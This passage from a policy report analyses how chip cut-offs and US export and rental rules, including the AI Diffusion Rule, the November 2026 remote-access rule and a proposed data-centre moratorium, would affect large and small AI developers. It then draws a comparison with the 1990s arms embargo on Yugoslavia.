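A cut-off of new chips would make deals for existing compute more attractive, because a developer could grow only by taking over compute from someone else. The developers with the most revenue could offer the most for it. Some owners might refuse to rent to a rival, but a government that wanted a cut-off to freeze how much compute each developer uses would have to restrict rentals too.

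### Minimum compute and buying ahead

The calculations so far ignore the possibility that a frontier model requires a minimum amount of compute. If the world's stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, the newcomer with 2% of it has 400,000. With no control it would reach 4.4 million in a year, and with purchases cut to a quarter it would reach 1.4 million. If training and running a frontier model takes 2 million, the newcomer can't do it under the proportional cut, even though its share more than doubles. A rival that starts with 10% of the stock already has 2 million, so it could develop a frontier model even if it were cut off from new purchases. A fixed minimum therefore makes every kind of restriction, including an equal cap, better for existing leaders than it appears from shares alone.

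The minimum compute needed to develop frontier AI depends partly on what the leading developers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. If matching the frontier means matching the leaders' latest models, a control that slows the leaders also slows the rise of the minimum.

The minimum for one training run can also be low. The final run for DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese developer released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about 2,000 chips for 58 days, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. But a developer needs compute for more than the final run. In earlier work, Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

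A developer under a cut-off could also get more research compute by moving some over from inference, the compute it uses to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, so it could have roughly doubled its research compute without new chips by stopping inference entirely. It would then have lost the revenue that pays for its chips, so the realistic gain is smaller. A newcomer with few customers would gain little this way because it already uses most of its compute for research.

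If a government announces a cut-off in advance, companies will also try to bring forward purchases, as Chinese companies did before some of the American controls. By the same formula, if every buyer brings forward a quarter of next year's planned purchases, shares are the same as under a cut to a quarter, and the newcomer reaches 4.7%. If only the newcomer can't raise the money in time, it has 2 units out of 145, and its share falls to 1.4%.

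That second outcome seems more likely. Chip makers can't greatly expand production in a few months, so buyers would compete for a roughly fixed supply, and a hyperscaler can commit billions of dollars at short notice. Advance warning would probably help the leaders more than the control itself did.

### Better algorithms help both sides

The calculations so far also leave out better algorithms, which developers could keep finding under a cut-off. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the standard account of how these affect large and small developers, adapted from a 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues on the efficient use of data. A developer spends money on compute, better hardware gives it more operations per dollar, and better algorithms give it more performance per operation. When either improves, a given level of performance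 becomes cheaper to reach, which the paper calls the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which it calls the performance effect. As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But large developers also benefit from the performance effect, so by the time a small developer can reproduce a capability, the large one has usually developed more advanced ones.

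*From AGI to ASI* (2026) divides the yearly growth of effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, into factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. Together they multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year. A cut-off from new chips would reduce the hardware and investment factors to 1, so effective compute would grow threefold a year.

Estimates of the algorithmic factor vary widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The safety report gives two- to sixfold, and *From AGI to ASI* cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for models that matched older ones with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median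 of about tenfold. It had little data and describes this method as quite unreliable.

If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need two and a half years after a cut-off to do what the leader could do on the day the cut-off began. This catching up is the access effect, and it would take a little over a year at the fast end of Tadepalli's range and five and a half years at the slow end. But the leader would also have been using better algorithms during that time, so it would still have ten times the effective compute.

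*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that a constant tenfold lead in compute eventually loses value. It uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs, to estimate a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The part of the loss that more compute can remove is proportional to C^(−0.155), where C is effective compute. Returns diminish so strongly that a developer with a small fixed budget eventually approaches the frontier, even if the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. With the paper's growth rates, the leader's advantage widens for a little over three years and then narrows.

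Under a cut-off, nobody could pull ahead by buying new chips, so the gap would start to narrow at once. By the same formula, if algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, the gap in loss between a large and a small chip holder would shrink by about 13% a year and halve in about five years.

But hardly anyone cares about loss as such. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which all three *Meek Models* researchers co-wrote, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures capability. Any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100, favours convergence because the leader has little room left to improve, but most measures without a limit do not. The paper gives the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants as few errors as possible in each piece, so a better model is worth less and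 less to her as models get close to perfect. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can manage, so for him a larger model can always be better.

The analysis compares budgets that grow at different rates. A cut-off would instead hold the ratio between them constant, which changes the result for measures without a limit. On the analysis's assumptions, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so a developer with a permanent tenfold lead in compute would always have an error rate about 30% below its rival's. If customers care about the ratio of error rates, the lead stays the same. If they care about task length, a lead of two hours to one could become 20 hours to ten as algorithms improved, which would widen the gap from one hour to ten even though the ratio stayed the same.

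In some markets, a small advantage is enough to win. Pilz and colleagues mention trading and litigation, where a model's value lies in beating an opponent. Even if a cut-off made the leading models nearly equal on every test, most of the profit in these markets could still go to whoever was slightly ahead.

This assumes that large and small developers get the same algorithms and benefit from them equally, which there are good reasons to doubt. Frontier developers now publish much less. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Developers can also release finished models for anyone to download. Small developers then don't have to train their own, but they still need compute to run them.

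Some algorithms also work better at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales the team could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. The transformer's predecessor needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

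The largest model tested had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for large scales are extrapolations. If they are right, small holders have gained less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates imply, and part of what looks like algorithmic progress was growth in compute. A cut-off would stop that growth, so algorithms might improve more slowly than 2.5-fold a year for everyone.

Automated research could have the opposite effect, mostly for the leaders. Tadepalli models a developer with a fixed number of chips and a fixed human staff, which is close to a developer's position under a cut-off. The chips run AI systems that do part of the research, and better algorithms let the same chips do more of it. This loop accelerates by itself in 49% of his simulations, though he says the inputs are too uncertain to treat that figure as a probability. A developer with ten times as many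 chips as its rivals could run ten times as many automated researchers, and if it kept their discoveries to itself, its algorithms would improve faster than its rivals'. However, the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments, which would be scarce under a cut-off even for the leaders.

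## What near-uniform rules say about existing holders

Since January 2025, American officials and legislators have drafted four near-uniform controls. Three rely on export licences: the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing draft that the press reported in March 2026, and a narrower rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The fourth, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt construction of AI data centres in the United States and ban chip exports to any country without similar safeguards.

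BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and never issued the March draft in its reported form. It has applied the November rule only briefly, and Congress has not passed the bill. Conclusions about who would gain from these measures therefore rest almost entirely on their wording, which does show how the drafters treat companies that already own many chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS counts chips by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips.

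The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any foreign country. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, could generally skip the application if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The strict existing rules for China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed in place. Buyers everywhere else, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced limits on quantity. The table lists the main limits, with their equivalents in H100s.

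| Who the limit applied to | Limit (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One recipient of small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All buyers under ordinary licences in one country, 2025 to 2027 combined | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved operator's chips in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| One approved operator's chips in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

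The limit of 50,000 chips was the same for every country. India's buyers would have shared as many chips as Luxembourg's, although India has about 2,000 times as many people. A government could get its country's limit doubled by giving the United States security assurances. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the review of an application otherwise depended on whether the country had used up its quota. BIS wanted to see a purchase order for the chips, so companies couldn't reserve part of the quota with speculative applications. But one large buyer with a real order could still have taken most of the quota before smaller buyers were ready.

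The approved operators in the table are companies that had passed a security review as "national validated end users". Each had its own allowance in each country, separate from the 50,000.

BIS limited the largest companies by percentage instead. A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to be a "universal validated end user", which would let it build data centres in most of the world under one authorisation. It could place up to 25% of its total AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and up to 7% in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

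A percentage limit lets companies that own more chips place more abroad. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned five million H100-equivalents and CoreWeave owned 0.85 million. Under the limit, Google could have placed about 350,000 in Malaysia and 1.25 million across all the countries outside the favoured group. CoreWeave could have placed about 60,000 in Malaysia, compared with 100,000 for an operator with national approval. The percentage limit therefore allowed more chips than the fixed allowance only for companies with at least 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which few had. Smaller American operators might have done better to apply for national approval, which was open, with some restrictions, to companies from most countries.

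The two kinds of limit also treated existing chips differently. Every chip a universal operator already owned counted towards its total, so a large stock at home increased what it could build abroad. Under the fixed limits, BIS counted only exports from 13 January 2025, when the rule took effect. It stopped counting chips that failed or that their owner moved or resold, so a buyer at its limit could replace them.

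BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply but counted chip imports against their allowances from January. A buyer that rushed to import chips in those four months would have used up allowance it needed later. This addresses the problem of buying ahead, but only for buyers with a fixed limit. An American company could have raised its foreign allowance by adding to its domestic stock during the same months.

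### A planned gap of one generation

BIS gave three reasons for the rule. Exporting advanced models or the chips to train them raises the risk that someone will steal or divert them, even in a friendly country. But foreign companies need many chips for the world to benefit from AI. And the United States must keep its technological lead, which may require American developers to build large data centres abroad. Letting AI spread in stages would also give officials time to understand the risks of one generation of models before the next one spread.

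The allowances for approved operators follow from this reasoning. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated how large a cluster of chips the most advanced models would need, and set the allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind that estimate. They rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, or about 2.8-fold a year, close to the growth of the world's compute in 2025. So the drafters intended these operators to grow quickly without catching up to the frontier. In the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent the 280,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 1, an approved operator's allowance in one country would have been about 170,000, and it would not have passed 280,000 until 2027.

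Companies from outside the favoured group could not easily have rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. A buyer in an allied country that used the licence exception had to certify that it would not rent them that much. BIS placed no new restrictions on using finished models over the internet, so an Indian company could have built products on OpenAI's models much more easily than it could have trained a rival model.

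Small developers could have done more than these figures suggest. With one year's allowance of small orders, a developer could have repeated the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about 68 days. But it would have been a year or more behind the frontier, with no chips left over for experiments or customers.

If BIS had enforced the rule, American developers would have gained an advantage over those in the middle group of countries, and developers in allied countries would have kept roughly their existing access. Among American companies, the rule favours the largest chip owners in their operations abroad. But it doesn't restrict purchases in the United States, where most of their chips are, so it would have done little to change the balance between, say, Google and Meta.

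Chip companies and a number of American partners and allies objected to the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration adopted part of the diplomatic complaint, objecting that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions and export controls. BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Formal repeal took another 18 months. Some buyers may have changed their plans in early 2025 because they expected limits, but nobody can use the rule to measure how such limits affect competition.

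### The worldwide draft of March 2026

The draft that the press reported in March 2026 would have restored a worldwide licence requirement, with the depth of review depending on the size of the installation. It is not entirely clear what happened to that draft. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March. The timing makes it likely that this rule contained the draft, but the government's regulatory agenda mentioned neither worldwide licences nor size tiers. It described the rule as a partial repeal of the Diffusion Rule, to be followed by a more streamlined framework for exporting American AI technology. The rule that BIS published in November has no general worldwide licence requirement and no size tiers.

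Reviewing exports by installation size would have been closer to an equal cap than the Diffusion Rule's percentages were, because large and small companies would have faced the same scrutiny for installations of the same size. It could have helped small foreign buyers if they got quick approval while large projects waited. But because the tiers applied to each installation rather than to a company's total, a company with many medium-sized sites could have faced lighter review than a newcomer with one large site. The tiers also applied to exports, so an American developer could have avoided them by building at home.

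### The rule of November 2026

The November rule is less uniform than either of its predecessors and deals mostly with renting. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, had been able to rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. The Commerce Department wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

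Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this is about 750 H100s. BIS adds together data centres that share resources and workloads as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. WilmerHale points out that the limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule allowed one recipient to get through small orders in a year.

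Repeating DeepSeek-V3's final training run on 750 H100s would take about five months. A Chinese developer might not get all 750, because the limit applies to the whole data centre and not to each tenant. If one Chinese company rents 700, renting 100 to another would put the operator over the limit. The operator could apply for a licence, which BIS would consider case by case, as it has done for sales of H200s to buyers in China since January 2026. But getting a licence takes work, and an operator would have more reason to do it for a large customer than for a start-up.

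An exemption lets operators provide any amount of computing power for systems that only recommend products or content, provided they report the arrangement. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes systems that generate text, images or other new content, or that contain a model that does. This slightly favours Chinese companies with large shopping or video businesses, which could move recommendation work to rented chips abroad and use their chips in China for training. A company that only develops language models has no such work to move.

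### American operators in the five added countries

BIS also added a licence requirement for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it sees a heightened risk of diversion. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, helped draw attention to the region. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies diverting chips to China.

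The licence exemption for American operators is the part of the rule that most clearly helps existing large holders. A Malaysian data-centre company has to apply for a licence and wait for a case-by-case decision, while Amazon or Google can import the same chips into Malaysia without one if the exporter files monthly reports. A Malaysian developer may therefore find it easier to rent chips from an American company than to buy them. The American company then owns more of the region's chips and decides who can use them. BIS may add more countries, which would give American operators the same advantage there.

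The exemption applies to American companies of any size, including small cloud companies. It covers only the licence requirement for the five countries. WilmerHale notes that American operators are not exempt from the limit on renting to Chinese companies, so they lose those customers just as other operators do.

Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority to control rentals, which it did not previously restrict. BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it that authority, but the bill never passed. If a court ruled against BIS on this point, the rental controls might be struck down. The licence requirement for the five countries would be easier to defend, since it covers chip shipments in the usual way.

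The rule also affects who can design AI chips. Under an earlier rule, a factory that makes or packages advanced processors must presume that they are controlled AI chips for data centres unless it can show otherwise. That rule treats designers that BIS has approved or authorised more favourably. For other designers, the November rule removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, as Morrison Foerster explains. This protects established designers from some new competitors. It could also make it harder for a developer that isn't already approved to reduce its dependence on Nvidia by designing its own chips, as Google did.

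### Chips that are already installed

The November rule applies indirectly to chips that are already installed. If an operator abroad switches its existing chips from permitted customers to Chinese ones above the limit, BIS treats the switch as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

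WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition those licences would lift. The threat is mainly to the operator's future supply of chips. For a company that plans to buy tens of thousands of Nvidia's next chips, losing access to them could cost far more than losing its Chinese tenants. An operator content with the chips it has risks less by ignoring the deadline, although BIS can impose other penalties for evasion.

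Earlier in 2026, BIS had been openly lenient about installed chips. Its guidance of 31 May confirmed that companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries need a licence for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere. But until further notice, bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). This applied even to operators that may have received chips without a valid licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026). Regulators have good reason to be lenient, since switching off a working data centre would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. But leniency also means that buyers who got chips before the rules became clear keep them, while more cautious buyers go without.

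The only reported change in behaviour so far preceded the rule. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres before BIS acted, according to The Tech Portal. The model predicts this buying ahead. It isn't known whether large companies reserved more than small ones, and an existing contract doesn't protect a company if the data centre operator needs a licence to keep serving it.

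BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November, but it kept the rule's worldwide claim of authority over AI chips made abroad with American technology. A future administration that wanted to require licences worldwide would already have that part of the legal basis.

### A freeze on construction at home

None of these export rules restricts what an American developer can buy for a data centre in Texas. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would restrict domestic developers by banning anyone in the United States from starting or continuing "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers" from the day it became law. The ban would end only when Congress passed one or more laws that expressly lifted it, required federal approval of AI products before release, prevented job losses from AI and shared AI's gains with the public.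 These laws would also have to ensure that future data centres didn't raise electricity bills or harm the climate, and give local communities the power to reject them.

The bill's broad definition of an AI data centre covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI servers, whatever its purpose. At the roughly 1,470 watts per chip that CoreWeave needed in 2024, 20 megawatts would run about 13,600 chips. A newcomer could try to stay below that number, but a site training large models would probably meet the first part of the definition anyway.

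The Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. The bill doesn't exempt allies or American companies' foreign sites. Few if any countries have such laws, so at first the ban would cover nearly the whole world. Developers in both Japan and California would be unable to expand with American hardware, so the bill comes closer than the export rules to cutting off everyone.

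The bill's two halves don't match exactly, however. A foreign country that passed comparable laws would escape the export ban without having to stop construction. If Canada passed such laws while Congress was still debating its own, Canadian data centres could import American chips and grow while American data centres stayed the same size. The bill also can't stop other countries from building with chips outside American jurisdiction, such as those China makes for itself. The United States would need a treaty to restrict foreign construction as firmly as American construction.

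### Would a moratorium favour existing owners?

Sanders presents the bill as a restraint on the largest companies. When he announced it on 25 March 2026, he objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill's findings also quote AI executives, including Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who have asked for regulation or said they would support a slowdown if others joined it.

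The bill leaves these companies' data centres running, which is the obvious objection to it. A company that finished building the day before the freeze would keep all its data centres, while one that had planned to start the day after would have to rent from existing owners. Those owners could charge more because the freeze had made their capacity scarce, and they might then have a financial reason to oppose the laws that would end it.

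The strength of this objection depends heavily on the word "upgrading", which the bill also leaves undefined. Suppose one company has a 100-megawatt data centre and its rival has only a plan for one. If the first company may replace its chips with new ones that do twice as much work per watt, it doubles its compute while its rival stays at zero, and a long moratorium would keep widening the gap. If replacing chips counts as upgrading, neither company can increase its compute this way. The definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, which suggests that installing new racks of faster chips would count. Replacing a broken chip with another of the same kind is harder to classify. If the freeze prohibited that too, existing owners would lose about a quarter of their compute in three years at the 9% annual failure rate that Meta found.

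On the other hand, the largest companies have the most construction to lose, because hyperscalers have been acquiring most new compute. The bill would also stop partly built sites, so billions of dollars already spent on unfinished data centres would earn nothing during the freeze. Ordinary grandfathering would protect those investments. Companies that expected the bill to pass would therefore hurry to finish sites, but would also risk more money on each site they started.

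The freeze would affect frontier developers much as any other cut-off would. DeepMind could draw on Google's reserve, while OpenAI and Anthropic would keep the compute their contracts guaranteed but could expand only by outbidding other tenants. A company with neither a data centre nor a long contract would be worst off, unless it did not need frontier-scale compute.

The moratorium would probably slow the biggest companies' growth the most in absolute terms, while protecting them from new rivals that need their own data centres. If companies can legally swap in faster chips, that protection matters more each year the freeze lasts.

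The bill would help settle such questions by requiring the Department of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, including its energy use and the financial vehicles behind it. Researchers already estimate CoreWeave's chip holdings from its electricity capacity, and with these reports they could make similar estimates for much of the country.

The bill is still a proposal. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June 2026 with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, the Associated Press judged the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report carried by PBS News as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

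## Case histories of arms embargoes on both sides of a war

Outside powers have several times refused to sell weapons to either side in a war. In some of these wars, one side already had most of the weapons when the embargo began. The best documented case is Yugoslavia, where a United Nations embargo lasted from 1991 to 1996 and for a long time protected the better-armed side. Embargoes on Spain in 1936, Palestine in 1948, and India and Pakistan in 1965 also formally treated both sides equally, but they did far less to preserve the initial balance of arms.

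### One embargo, very unequal armies

Yugoslavia was a federation of six republics that broke apart in 1991 and 1992. Bosnia, the most mixed republic, was 43% Muslim, 31% Serb and 17% Croat, according to Harland (2018), in *Elite Bargains and Political Deals Project*. When it became independent in the spring of 1992, three armies began to fight over it. The government's army was mostly Muslim. The Bosnian Serbs, with help from neighbouring Serbia, wanted to break away. The Bosnian Croats, with help from neighbouring Croatia, fought first alongside the government, then against it, and from March 1994 alongside it again.

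The arms embargo began before the war in Bosnia. On 25 September 1991, while Serbs and Croats were fighting in Croatia, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 713, which barred all deliveries of weapons and military equipment to Yugoslavia. In January 1992 the Council declared that the embargo covered every state that emerged from the federation.

Suppliers applied even this simple rule differently, because the Security Council did not list the banned items and each supplier used its own list. The National Intelligence Council's *Lifting the Arms Embargo*, a declassified assessment that the CIA and other American intelligence agencies agreed on in May 1994, suggested that Russia was probably using an old Soviet list that left out military transport helicopters.

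The important inequality was in the stocks of arms. Yugoslavia had stored huge quantities of arms in Bosnia to prepare for a long war against a Soviet invasion. The Serb-dominated Yugoslav army gave much of its equipment to the Bosnian Serbs when it officially withdrew from Bosnia in 1992. The National Intelligence Council judged that the Bosnian Serbs had inherited most of the stockpile and could fight on for years at the rate they were using it. Its estimates for March 1994 show how large the resulting imbalance was.

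| | Bosnian Serbs | Bosnian government | Bosnian Croats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | up to 85,000 | 100,000–130,000 | 40,000–50,000 |
| Tanks | 400–600 | 20–30 | 40–50 |
| Heavy mortars, rocket launchers and artillery | 1,000–1,400 | 200–300 | 50–80 |
| Combat aircraft | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the middle of each range, the Serbs had 88% of the tanks in Bosnia and the government had 4%.

Other estimates differ in detail. *The Military Balance in Bosnia and Its Effect on the Prospects* (United States Institute of Peace, 1995) records a June 1995 briefing by two military analysts, Norman Cigar and Zalmay Khalilzad. Cigar estimated that the Serbs had eight to ten times as many tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces as the government and the Croats combined. For tanks alone, Khalilzad estimated 390 to 450 on the Serb side and 100 to 135 on the other, a lead of only three or four to one.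 He warned that the intelligence varied widely. But the sources agree that the Serbs had at least 390 tanks and several times as many heavy weapons as their opponents, and that their opponents had about twice as many soldiers.

Cigar explained that heavy weapons let the Serbs take and hold ground without losing many men. They advanced quickly in the opening months and held about 70% of Bosnia for much of the war.

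The Bosnian government could not easily escape this position by buying arms. Serb and Croat forces surrounded its territory, and the National Intelligence Council thought the embargo succeeded because of this isolation. UN peacekeepers had no authority to inspect cargo planes or stop arms moving overland. The council found that the embargo limited mainly the Bosnian government, with little effect on Croatia and virtually none on Serbia and the Bosnian Serbs.

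Without an embargo the Serbs could have bought more tanks too, but equal purchases would have helped the government more because it started with far fewer. If each side had bought 200 tanks, the government would have gone from about 25 to 225 and the Serbs from about 500 to 700, cutting the Serb lead from 20 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Open trade would have left the government no better off than the embargo did only if the Serbs had bought at least 20 tanks for every one the government bought.

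### How the Serb lead wore away

The Bosnian government survived the first years of the war on weapons that Yugoslavia had stored in government-held areas, captured small arms, and limited local production. It also smuggled in weapons from abroad. In September 1992 the CIA found an Iranian Boeing 747 full of weapons for the government at Zagreb airport in Croatia. The United States protested and Croatia confiscated the cargo, but other shipments got through until Croatia cut off deliveries in April 1993, when Croats and Muslims were fighting each other.

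Deliveries recovered in 1994. The United States had just helped the Muslims and Croats make peace, and the Croatian president asked whether it would object if Iranian arms came through his country again. President Clinton decided not to object. His ambassador told the Croatians that he had "no instructions", and the next plane landed on 4 May with sixty tons of explosives and equipment. By early 1995 Iranian cargo planes were landing in Croatia three times a week. American agencies never agreed on the total delivered. The State Department estimated 5,000 tons up to January 1996, and the CIA estimated 14,000 tons by the end of that year.

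Croatia decided which arms passed through its territory and kept a share of each shipment, perhaps 30%. The National Intelligence Council noted that Croatia especially wanted secure radios and transport equipment. It let rifles, mortars and antitank missiles through but was much less willing to allow tanks and artillery, because it feared that the Bosnian government would use them against the Bosnian Croats if the new alliance failed.

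The government was well placed to use the kind of weapons it received. It had more volunteers than weapons, so each new rifle put another soldier on the front. The Serbs, by contrast, were short of soldiers. They had to hold a front of about 1,600 kilometres with recruits from a small, ageing population, and so many soldiers deserted that commanders used force to keep units in place. Cigar cited a Bosnian Serb general who said in 1994 that 46% of the officers had left. An inventory of Serb weapons could therefore overstate the army's strength, because it would include any tanks that lacked crews.

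The Bosnian Serbs also could not use their inherited weapons for long without constant supply from a patron. Tanks and heavy guns need fuel, spare parts and maintenance, much of which came secretly from Belgrade, the Serbian capital. Harland writes that Belgrade also provided intelligence, ammunition and wages, but never quite enough support to win the war.

By June 1995, the analysts at the United States Institute of Peace thought the balance was slowly moving away from the Serbs. Cigar said even a small supply of arms had steadied the government's position since 1993. The change is hard to quantify because Khalilzad's 1995 figures for the government include the Croats. Cigar thought the government had built a good light infantry but would lose a great many men if it attacked tanks and artillery without heavy weapons of its own.

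Croatia, the most useful comparison in the war, was under the same embargo for the same years and also began without a proper army. But it had a long coast and borders with countries at peace, it captured heavy equipment from the Serbs in 1991, and it could buy arms on the world market. In the summer and autumn of 1995 the Croatian army drove back the Serbs, first in Croatia and then, with the Bosnian government's army and the Bosnian Croats, across western Bosnia. NATO aircraft bombed Bosnian Serb positions in the same weeks. Harland gives the ground offensives more credit than the bombing for ending the war. That view is contested, but few would dispute that the Croatian army, which the embargo was supposed to keep weak, did much of the damage to the Serb forces.

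Thus the same rule held one poorly armed buyer down for three years and barely delayed another. The difference between them was mostly geography.

### The argument over lifting it

Diplomats fought hard over whether to exempt the Bosnian government from the arms embargo. On 29 June 1993 a group of non-aligned countries put the exemption to a vote in the Security Council. Six members, including the United States, voted for it and none voted against. The other nine, including Britain, France, Russia and China, abstained, and the proposal failed because it needed nine votes in favour.

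Supporters of the exemption appealed to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The UN had by then declared six Bosnian towns "safe areas", but few countries wanted to send enough troops to defend them. The supporters argued that if the Council would not protect the Bosnians, it should at least let them protect themselves. Pakistan's representative complained that the safe areas had become a way of freezing the situation to the full advantage of the Serbs, according to the UN's inquiry into the fall of Srebrenica, one of the six towns (*Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35*, 1999).

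Britain and France led the opposition to the exemption. Both had peacekeepers in Bosnia and expected more weapons to worsen the war. Britain's representative argued that it would be hard to supply arms to one side while UN troops stood between the two. France's representative said the exemption would wreck the peace talks under way in Geneva. British and French diplomats privately expected Russian weapons to reach the Serbs if others armed the Muslims. Corwin, the chief political officer of the UN peacekeepers in Sarajevo, thought a wider war would also create more refugees, which European governments wanted to prevent.

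The National Intelligence Council accepted that the embargo hurt only one side, but predicted that lifting it for the government alone would intensify the fighting without ending it. It thought the Serbs would probably attack before the new arms arrived, and that the isolated safe areas in the east would quickly fall once the UN left. Belgrade would send whatever the Serbs needed to avoid defeat. The government's soldiers could use mortars and antitank missiles almost at once, but they would need large numbers of tanks and guns, several months of training, and workshops to repair their equipment before they could retake much land.

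Cigar conceded that this waiting period was dangerous and suggested that Western aircraft might have to provide cover during it. Khalilzad, who favoured lifting the embargo, pointed out other ways to help. The embargo did not prohibit providing training or intelligence, and the United States was already giving such help to Slovenia, which was under the same embargo.

Events tested these predictions only partly. The Iranian shipments of 1994 and 1995 in effect partially lifted the embargo. The council had expected violations on a militarily significant scale to provoke most of the same Serb reactions as a formal decision to lift the embargo, yet the UN mission survived until the end of the war, perhaps because few heavy weapons came through. But in July 1995, with the embargo still in force and peacekeepers in the country, Serb forces captured Srebrenica and another safe area, Žepa, and killed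 some 8,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. Keeping the embargo did not prevent the disaster that its defenders feared would follow if it were lifted. Nobody can know whether lifting it in 1993 would have prevented that disaster or brought it on sooner.

The UN concluded in 1999 that the embargo "did little more than freeze in place the military balance" and left the Serbs dominant. "Freeze" fits 1992 and 1993 better than 1995, when the government had many more rifles and Croatia had a capable army. The UN also faulted the Security Council for doing too little to protect a member state after stopping it from arming itself, though it did not think that imposing the embargo had necessarily been a mistake.

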